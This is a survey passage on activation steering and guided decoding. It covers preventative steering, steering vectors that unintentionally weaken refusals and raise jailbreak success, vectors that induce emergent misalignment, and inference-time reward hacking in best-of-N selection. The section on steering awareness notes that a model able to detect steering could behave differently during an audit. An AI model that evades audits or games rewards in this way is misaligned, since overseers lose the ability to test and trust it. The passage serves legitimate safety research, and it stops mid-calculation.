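Adding an unwanted trait to a model during fine-tuning can help prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain flattering answers, and matching them requires a shift of 3 along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary fine-tuning would build that shift into the weights, and the developer would have to subtract 3 every time the model ran. If the developer adds 3 during training, the model already matches the flattery, so training should change the weights less in that direction. When the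 developer removes the vector after training, the model should be about as sycophantic as it was before.

Preventative steering changes the model's weights, as other fine-tuning does, so every downloaded copy includes the protection. But the developer has to anticipate the unwanted trait before training, and can't use the method against a hostile prompt that appears later.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering in nine setups with models from several families. Each model had to learn a wanted trait, such as answering in French, from data that also showed an unwanted one, such as sycophancy or hate speech. Of the four existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training.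 In the three setups where a prompt could not bring out that trait, inoculation prompting did poorly, while preventative steering worked in two.

Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with a temporary LoRA that has learned the unwanted trait. One version preserved the wanted trait about as well as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure of the difference.

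Steering during training can also interfere with learning. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 64% to 94%. With an "evil" persona vector added during training, accuracy collapsed, although the results varied a lot between runs. The model may have produced too few correct answers to reward, as with the password-locked models that reinforcement learning failed to unlock in mathematics.

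Subtracting a vector while the model is in use can make each answer worse, just as plain addition worsened Llama's general knowledge, but the developer can switch the vector off. Adding a vector during training does no further harm once the model is in use, but the developer must retrain the model to recover any skills it failed to learn.

### One strength for every condition

Researchers often tune a vector for the conditions in which they test it. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tried to get closer to real use by fixing one strength for each method. Each method then had to pass three tests: control the target behaviour reliably, preserve scores on general benchmarks, and keep working when the form of the prompt changed. They judged the third test by the worst result, not the average.

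The full comparison tested refusal on four models with two methods, difference-in-means and inference-time intervention (ITI), both of which add a fixed direction. None of the eight model-method combinations passed all three gates.

| Gate | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|
| Reliable control | 0 of 8 |
| General capability | 4 of 8, all difference-in-means |
| Changed prompts | 1 of 8, difference-in-means on Gemma-7B |

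Steering can have an effect and still fail the first gate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, difference-in-means raised accuracy on the refusal task from 66% to 78%, but the gate also requires a high enough final score and little variation between inputs. Whether a method passes therefore depends on where Ding and colleagues set the thresholds.

Many of the failures at the third gate came from one change of text format, which left the average probability of the target answer near 0.5 on every model. That looks like guessing between two options, so these older, small models may not have understood the question. Changes of role or template had milder and less consistent effects, and sometimes improved refusal. The benchmark shows that a good result at a hand-picked strength is not enough to justify using a vector in a product. It uses multiple-choice questions and steers by plain addition, so it doesn't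 show how StMP or capping would perform.

### Models that notice steering

A safety test that relies on steering, such as the AuditBench investigation, is easier to interpret if the model can't tell that anyone has changed its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when a concept vector had been added and to name the concept. Before training, detection rates were between 0 and 8%. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and named 71% of the concepts. None of the seven models gave false positives.

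The skill was fairly narrow. The models recognised vectors that pointed in similar directions to those from training, but almost never noticed vectors from methods that produced quite different directions. Detecting steering also didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

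Training Gemma 2 9B to detect steering also lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Developers have little reason to train a model this way, but a model that learned to detect steering by some other route could behave differently during an audit, even if it could not counteract the steering vector.

Some resistance to steering appears without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while still being steered. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and none of the models did it in 7,892 trials without steering. When the prompt told Llama to get back on track if it noticed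 itself going off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%.

This is the same Llama model that Herbster and colleagues steered towards honesty. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such self-correction could counteract helpful steering as well as harmful steering, since the model can't distinguish between them. However, their experiments steered the model off topic. An honesty vector leaves the model on topic, so the vector may trigger self-correction less often.

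## Steering vectors for harmless purposes that weakened refusals

Developers use honesty vectors to make a model safer, but they may also steer for ordinary product reasons, such as getting answers in a particular format. Several studies from 2026 found that vectors built for harmless purposes made models more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when someone was trying to defeat the safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can do this too, so it isn't necessarily safer than steering. The most successful repair so far removed nearly all of the added risk, but only in tests on three fairly small models.

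### A vector for compliance and a vector for JSON

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use. The compliance vector was meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests, and the JSON vector to make it answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read.

For the compliance vector, the researchers paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a refusal and a willing reply, and found the main direction separating the model's activations on the two kinds of reply. They added this direction at nine layers. For the JSON vector, they compared the activations for 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Then, at one layer, they set each activation's component along the average difference to its usual value for JSON requests, which is the same operation as Le and colleagues' graft.

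Both vectors did their intended job on three instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9%, 6% | 61%, 74% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2%, 0% | 63%, 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18%, 1% | 69%, 81% |

The researchers then gave the models 400 undisguised harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% (elsewhere the paper gives 4% and 36%), which means the model answered about 146 more of the harmful requests. The same steering had prevented two refusals per hundred harmless requests. The JSON vector was not designed to affect refusals, but it raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

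The next test used automated attacks, in which software keeps revising a harmful request based on the model's answers. The attacker could only send text and read the replies, and had no control over the steering. These are the results for Llama-2.

| Attack | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack, 400 requests | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| Another attack, 50 requests | 20% | 34% | 26% |
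| Weakest attack, 50 requests | 10% | 20% | 14% |

Under the strongest attack, compliance steering also raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 73% to 93%. These high rates reflect the models' existing vulnerability as much as the vectors' effect, since the attack already succeeded about three times in four without steering. Still, steering reduced the share of requests that Llama-2 resisted from 23% to 5%. The smaller tests are less informative, because a rise from 10% to 14% is only two requests out of 50.

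The compliance results may overstate the danger to a careful developer. Xiong and colleagues chose the steering strength to get good answers while keeping the refusal rate on harmful questions low. A developer who wanted to keep the safeguards would have looked for a high refusal rate on those questions. The size of the effect also depends on which automatic judge classifies the responses. On another set of harmful requests, the unsteered Llama-3 refused 25% according to one judge and 86% according to another. After compliance steering, these figures fell to 11% and 30%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

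### Damage that shows up under attack

A developer could miss this problem by testing only plain harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The steered models kept their general abilities and mostly still refused plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks worked much more often. This happened even with steering designed to preserve proper refusals. Goyal and Daumé also reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering and found that none had tested whether related safeguards held up under attack.

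*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found a similar gap with vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy. Without an attack, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple attacks that reuse a fixed text, increases often exceeded 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points, but some vectors lowered the rate by up to 50 points.

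The study included four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the average absolute change in attack success rate, in percentage points, so rises and falls don't cancel out.

| Model size | No attack | One simple attack | Another simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The three larger models shifted far more under attack than the smallest one, but the 32B model shifted less than the 14B model under one of the two attacks. Four sizes from one family are too few to predict what would happen in the largest current systems.

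### Overlap with the refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction in activation space that largely controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. A steering vector built for another purpose can weaken refusals if it points partly against this direction.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the refusal direction is *r* = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with *r* measures how far the activation extends towards refusal. Suppose also that the model refuses when this score is above 3.5. A plain harmful request with the activation (2, 4) scores

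2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4

and the model refuses it. Now a developer adds a formatting vector, *v* = (0.6, −0.8). Its dot product with *r* is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so each unit of steering strength lowers the refusal score by 0.28. At a strength of 2, the plain request still scores 3.84 and the model refuses. But if a jailbreak has already lowered the request's score to 3.8, the same steering takes it to 3.24 and the model answers. At a strength of 5, even the plain request falls to 3.0. A vector can therefore use up a safety margin without any visible effect until an attack comes along.

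Both *v* and *r* have a length of 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity, which is negative when the two directions partly oppose each other. In five of the six models in the *Safety Pitfalls* experiments, similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected one simple attack. In the smallest model, it accounted for almost none.

The same study also tested whether the overlap causes the damage, by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along *r*:

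new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *r*)*r*

In the example, this changes *v* to (0.768, −0.576), which has a dot product of zero with *r*. If overlap with *r* fully explained the weakened refusals, the new vector would not affect them. But the average shift in attack success rate shrank by only 15 to 25% in five models, and by 11% in the smallest. The overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but it directly explains only a small part of the damage. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the removed part.

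Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, show that dissimilar vectors can act on the same mechanism, which is another reason to distrust similarity as a safety check. They built refusal vectors by three methods and traced which connections inside two small models carried the effect. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, yet they worked through largely the same connections.

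Part of the damage seems to happen at the start of an answer. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, where a model begins to either refuse or help, and later tokens tend to continue what those started. Xiong and colleagues found that both of their vectors changed the next-token probabilities most in these first tokens. This helps explain the JSON result, because an answer that opens with JSON skips the usual opening of a refusal.

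### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering can also harm behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion weights to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or, as a deliberate test of safeguards, suppress refusals. They measured each vector's effects on nine aspects of safety, using 18 datasets. They call the side effects entanglement, and measure it as the square root of the average squared change in the scores that the vector wasn't meant to change. Changes of 1, −1 and 7 points give √((1 + 1 + 49) ÷ 3), or about 4.1. Because the changes are squared, rises and falls don't cancel out, and one large change counts for more than several small ones.

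Side effects were largest for social behaviour, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and for moral and political judgement. They exceeded 10 points on Llama-3.1 8B and were around 5 on the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points in every case, so a developer who checked only those would miss these side effects.

The side effects were also hard to predict from a vector's purpose. Vectors meant to stop a model from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. On Llama, they also weakened refusals, increased open bias and worsened moral judgement, even with conditional steering, which reduced side effects in most other cases. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering one concept also shifts others.

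### Harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals too

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusals without anyone intending it. Razin and colleagues later found that even DPO training meant to teach refusals can make a model refuse less.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when this happens. In the paper's tests, ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage, but the damage was much greater when the model initially refused the harmless requests in the training data and learned to answer them instead. Under some conditions, the model learned a general habit of not refusing, which carried over to harmful requests. How the harmless examples were written could change the rate of harmful answers more than tenfold.

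A developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests would naturally fine-tune it on requests it wrongly refuses. A compliance vector has the same aim, and both methods can also weaken refusals of harmful requests. However, Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for damaging examples, so a typical set of wrongly refused requests may do less harm.

### Emergent misalignment from a vector

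Fine-tuning on bad examples can do broader damage. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example about power or society. Herbster and colleagues later tried to correct this emergent misalignment by steering. Other researchers have produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. It differs from a jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving badly elsewhere.

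Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector could cause the same damage. They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and recorded how the training changed the activations for identical prompts. They used the average change as a steering vector and added it to the original model at a few middle layers. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

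| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vector weakened refusals more than the fine-tuning did in every model, and a second benchmark gave the same result. The steered models' harmful answers were also more relevant to the question, because they contained less stray programming content than the fine-tuned models' answers.

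This doesn't mean steering is inherently more dangerous than training. Cao and colleagues used a strength of 3, which adds three times the average shift that fine-tuning caused at each chosen layer. In a separate test on the 27B model, with the vector added at other layers, a strength of 1 produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of the requests. The rate reached 37% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, but only because the model was then writing nonsense. Both benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests, so they measure lost refusals more than the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues described.

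The result depends heavily on how the researchers build the vector. When they repeated the procedure on the 27B model with secure code, the steered model gave no harmful answers. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests on one benchmark and 15% on the other, so the harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals even though the vector taken from it did not. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of which method is safer, but it covers one model and one dataset, and the researchers didn't report whether the vector improved the model's code.

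### Repairs

The simplest repair is to include refusals of harmful requests in the data used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with willing replies and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. With the new vector and no attack, Llama-3 complied with 5% of harmful requests, down from 36% with the original vector and close to the 4% without steering. Under the strongest attack, compliance fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%, a difference of one request in 100. Xiong and colleagues tested the repair on only one model, and similar precautions by Goyal and Daumé did not prevent steering from weakening refusals under attack.

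Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, improved on subtracting the known refusal direction. Their method learns which direction to subtract from the vector, in a small training run with three aims:

- The steered model should be at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one.
- The vector should keep its intended effect.
- Refusals of harmless requests should not increase.

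They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table averages the attack success rate over these three traits and seven conditions, six with an attack and one without.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
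| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept at least 88% of the original effect on average, and they also worked against three types of attack not used in training. In the worst case for Llama, the rate fell from 51% to 8%, compared with 5% without steering. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 points. All three aims proved necessary. When Li and Kasneci kept only the safety aim for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the vector lost its intended effect.

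This is good evidence that much of the damage can be separated from a vector's intended effect. But the method needs access to gradients and a set of harmful prompts, and the researchers didn't test it on models larger than 14B parameters. A runtime monitor outside the model could catch some of the harmful answers that remain.

A model that bad training has already misaligned is harder to repair. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, the best steering setting lowered the misalignment score only from 71 to 50. Further training worked better but still left much of the misalignment.

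### Testing the model with its interventions

A safety test of the original weights doesn't cover a model with a steering vector, just as it doesn't cover a fine-tuned copy. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or its layers change. Developers should run the same tests with steering off to see what the vector has added.

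The tests need to include plain harmful requests, the same requests under attack, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Testing grows quickly if a product combines vectors. Five vectors that can each be on or off give 32 versions of the model, even if each vector has only one strength. A developer who can't test them all should limit which combinations the product can use.

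## Guiding each token with a reward model instead of training on it

Guided decoding uses an outside score to change which tokens a model chooses, without changing the model's activations as a steering vector would. In theory, it aims at the same result as reinforcement learning. It has brought some models without instruction training up to the level of their trained versions while acting on less than half of their tokens. But it adds computation to every answer, and searching too hard for a high score makes the answers worse.

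### A target shared with reinforcement learning

Developers who train against a reward model usually want high scores from a model that stays close to the original. A model that strays far tends to lose old abilities, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, and has more room to exploit flaws in the reward model. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the changed model gives it *q*(*y*), then

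KL = sum over all answers of *q*(*y*) × log(*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*))

with natural logarithms. KL is zero when the two models agree completely, and large when the changed model often gives answers that the original hardly ever gave.

Reinforcement learning, DPO and guided decoding all try to solve one problem, according to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They look for the *q* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

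average reward − β × KL

The number β sets the price of moving away from the original. The solution multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows with the reward *r*(*y*):

*q*\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any *q*, the quantity above equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of *q* from *q*\*. The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *q*\*, so *q*\* maximizes the quantity.

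Reinforcement learning approaches these probabilities by adjusting the weights. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged and tries to apply the factor exp(*r* ÷ β) while the model writes. Nobody can do this directly for whole answers, because computing *Z* requires summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

### From whole answers to single tokens

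A reward model scores a finished answer, but guidance has to act on an unfinished one. A value function fills the gap by estimating, from the text so far, how good the finished answer will be. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value *V* as the average reward if the original model writes the rest. The new probability of a token is then proportional to

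original probability × exp(*V* ÷ β)

where *V* is the value of the text with that token added. This is the same as adding *V* ÷ β to the token's logit. Suppose the model is choosing between three tokens and β is 1.

| Original probability | Value | Probability × exp(value) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The average value rises from 0.50 to 1.06 with a KL penalty of 0.30, for a net score of about 0.77. Always choosing the third token would give the full value of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for drift and raises the third token's probability to 0.66.

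Mudgal and colleagues train the value function in two ways. In the first, which comes from a 2021 method called FUDGE, the original model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a network learns to predict the final score from each partial answer. The second uses the fact that a partial answer's value equals the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This lets the network learn from answers that other models generated.

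The average reward is not quite the right value for the original problem, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Q♯*. The exact version is

*V* = β × log(average of exp(*r* ÷ β))

where the average still runs over endings that the original model might write. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 for certain, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chances. Both average 1, but with β at 1 the second has an exact value of 1.43. It deserves the higher value because guidance will continue, and can make the better ending more likely.

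Training and guidance share a target, but one can get closer to it than the other. Zhou and colleagues tested models on a puzzle in which several paths leave a central point and only one leads to the goal. Ordinary training had taught the models to pick the first step at random. Guiding them with Q♯ or controlled decoding produced nearly perfect accuracy, while retraining the weights with REINFORCE or RPO did no better than chance. The value function can also be much smaller than the model it guides. On math problems, a value model with 1 billion weights improved a language model with 70 billion.

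The other early token-level method does without a value function. In *ARGS* (2024), Khanov, Burapacheep and Li take the *k* likeliest next tokens, attach each to the text, and have an ordinary reward model score the results. They add a multiple of that score to the language model's own score for the token. The computation for each token is

one pass through the language model + *k* passes through the reward model

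With *k* at 10 and two models of equal size, each token takes 11 passes instead of one. On a test of helpful and harmless answers, ARGS raised the average reward by about 20% over ordinary decoding, and GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good 64% of the time. Giving the reward too much weight lowered the average reward.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-*N* sampling is simpler. The model writes *N* complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. It needs no value function or access to logits, so a deployer with a reward model can use it through an ordinary text interface.

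The method has no β, but its distance from the original has a known limit:

KL ≤ log *N* − (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*

The limit comes from ranking every possible answer by reward and giving each a position *u* between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single random answer is equally likely to have any position, while the best of *N* has density *N* × *u*^(*N* − 1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between the two is log *N* plus (*N* − 1) times the average of log *u* for the best of *N*, and that average is −1 ÷ *N*. For *N* = 8 the limit is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2. For *N* = 512 it is only 5.2, so generating 64 times as many answers makes the limit a little over four times as large.

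Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-8 picks the better one 255 times in 256, and the true KL is 0.67. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with most long texts. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the original model at most *N* ÷ (*N* + 1) of the time, or 89% for *N* = 8.

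For the same KL divergence, best-of-*N* often achieves at least as much reward as reinforcement learning, which makes it a strong baseline. Its main drawbacks are that the user has to wait for complete answers and that a high reward can require a very large *N*. Mudgal and colleagues reduce both problems by choosing among short blocks of text while the model generates the answer. Their method reached the same reward with up to ten times fewer candidates.

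How a developer divides the candidates between blocks also matters. Early mistakes do more harm because everything after them builds on them, so *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) uses more candidates for the early blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each. This beat best-of-30 with the same amount of computation in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task, including mathematics on seven of eight models. On one 7-billion-weight model, it also controlled sentiment much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

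### Sparse Junction Steering

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also concentrate the effort, but they let the model's own uncertainty decide where. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of probability × log probability)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. When entropy is above a threshold, a value model scores the ten most likely tokens and shifts their probabilities. Otherwise, the language model continues as usual. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. At that threshold, the method would not guide the three-token example above, which has an entropy of 0.90, but it would guide a choice among four tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which has an entropy of 1.28.

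The researchers also tried guiding random tokens, the first tokens of each answer, and tokens chosen by how far back the model's attention reached. Choosing tokens by entropy worked best overall. Guiding the first tokens worked about as well on harmful requests when the share of guided tokens was small, which fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer. It worked less well on ordinary requests, where the uncertain tokens are spread fairly evenly.

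To train the value model, Hu and colleagues scored about 117,000 answers with a reward model and fine-tuned a copy of the language model with LoRA, which took a few hours on one GPU. Earlier methods trained the value model to predict the final reward at every token, and its predictions barely changed after the first few. Hu and colleagues require only that the predictions average to the reward. When they inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through answers, the new value model scored it 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the text, compared with 1.3 for the earlier kind. The looser rule leaves individual values undetermined, since predictions of 1 and 3 have the same average as 3 and 1, so the support for it comes more from such tests than from theory.

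Guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings. Hu and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 2 times the computation of ordinary decoding, compared with 8 times for best-of-8 and 10 times for guiding every token. The estimate for sparse guidance leaves out the language model's own pass, and the one for best-of-8 leaves out scoring the eight answers, so sparse guidance would still need less computation in a fuller count. The best results came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, and guiding more than that often lowered quality.

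Qwen3 base models with 20 to 40% of their tokens guided matched the official instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. The main tests used a reward model as judge, from the same family as the one that produced the training scores. A second check, in which GPT-4o rated 100 answers per test from 1 to 10, is therefore more convincing.

| Model and requests | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, every token guided | Base, sparse guidance |
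|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, harmful | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, ordinary | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

The guided Qwen models perform as well as the tuned ones on ordinary requests and better on harmful ones. The Llama model improves a great deal but stays well behind on both, although Hu and colleagues report that guided Llama base models reach parity on safety. All answers stopped at 256 tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about long pieces of work.

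Sparse guidance also works well with best-of-*N*. Adding it cut the time per test from 85 to 9 seconds on Qwen3 4B and from 51 to 3 seconds on the Llama model, at matched quality. Memory use roughly doubled because the value model also has to be loaded.

### What the model never proposes

Guidance can only choose among the original model's candidate tokens. A token with zero probability stays at zero, and the reward model never scores a token outside the ten most likely. The same limit applies to whole answers. If a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-8 has a 0.08% chance of including one, and best-of-512 has only a 5% chance. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, as experiments with password-locked models showed in mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning can supply answers that the model would never have written.

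This explains much of the gap between Qwen and Llama. The Llama base models repeated themselves far more, copied more of the question into their answers and rarely organised a reply into steps. The Qwen base models already wrote much like assistants. Without guidance, one of them refused to help with hacking on the grounds that it was "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI", which suggests that its training data included chatbot replies. Guidance probably had less to improve in the Qwen models than the term "base model" implies.

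One response is to use the reward model to propose tokens too. When entropy is high, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model's gradients to calculate which token would raise the reward most. The method inserts that token, lets the language model continue, repeats this a few times and keeps the best continuation. The candidates scored higher than those from plain sampling.

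They also tested resistance to an attack that gets past refusals. On Llama-3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 54% of the time without guidance, 43% with ARGS, 34% with best-of-64 and 26% with their method. None of the three methods made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a 3B model with a weaker reward model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without guidance and 59% with the best method.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can also miss important tokens, because a model can be sure of a token that matters a great deal. If an attacker makes a model confident about starting a harmful answer, sparse guidance will not intervene there.

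### Scores for unfinished text

Reward models learn from complete answers, so they can give an unfinished sentence a low score just because it is unfinished. Hu and colleagues compared ARGS with their own value model, both guiding every token. On ordinary requests to Qwen3 1.7B, the judge's average score was 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS and 5.53 with the value model. ARGS made this model much worse, so its early success on one dataset doesn't carry over to every model.

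A proper value function can also give poor estimates, because it usually learns from text that the original model wrote, while guidance soon leads to text that the original would rarely write. Zhou and colleagues address this by training the value function in rounds. In each round, the guided model writes the first part of an answer, the original model finishes it, and the value function learns from the result. This keeps the estimates accurate on the kind of text that guidance produces, but it requires more training.

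### Searching too hard

Even a good reward model makes mistakes, and a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose its scores are reliable except for the top-scoring 5% of answers, which are worse than their scores suggest. A single random answer falls in that group 5% of the time, the highest-scoring of 8 answers does 34% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does 92% of the time. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

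In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, with *N* up to 512. Their remedy uses a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The method lowers an answer's score when the prediction is far off, because a large error means the answer is unusual. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

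| Test | Reward model, best *N* | Reward model, *N* = 512 | Reward and penalty, *N* = 512 | Penalty alone, *N* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the hardest test for the reward model, choosing from 512 answers lost nine tenths of the accuracy reached with a well-chosen *N*. Ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked far better on that test. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the benefit may come from layout, because the penalty favours answers in the requested format. Favouring typical answers could also discard an unusual but correct one.

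Using a stronger reward model than the fairly old one in that experiment doesn't remove the problem. Lin and Zhang used a leading reward model from 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-*N* answers has at most one turning point as *N* grows. A developer can therefore look for a single peak. Their method, HedgeTune, finds it using a sample of answers scored by both the reward model and a trusted source, such as a judge too slow for everyday use. Training against the same flawed reward can go wrong in the same way, but a developer who discovers the problem with best-of-*N* can lower *N* at once instead of retraining.

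### When training becomes cheaper

Guidance costs something on every token, while training costs a lot once and nothing extra afterwards. The break-even point is

tokens = (cost of training − cost of preparing the guidance) ÷ extra cost per token

Preparation can take a lot of computation. If the 117,000 answers behind Hu and colleagues' value model averaged 300 tokens, three rounds of training covered about 105 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as a single pass through the model, so the total is equivalent to about 0.3 billion single-token passes. Supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of text would take the same computation and add none at inference, so token-level guidance saves computation only when it replaces a method that needs more than supervised fine-tuning does.

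Suppose reinforcement learning for the same purpose would take 10 billion passes, answers are 300 tokens long, and the reward or value model is as large as the language model.

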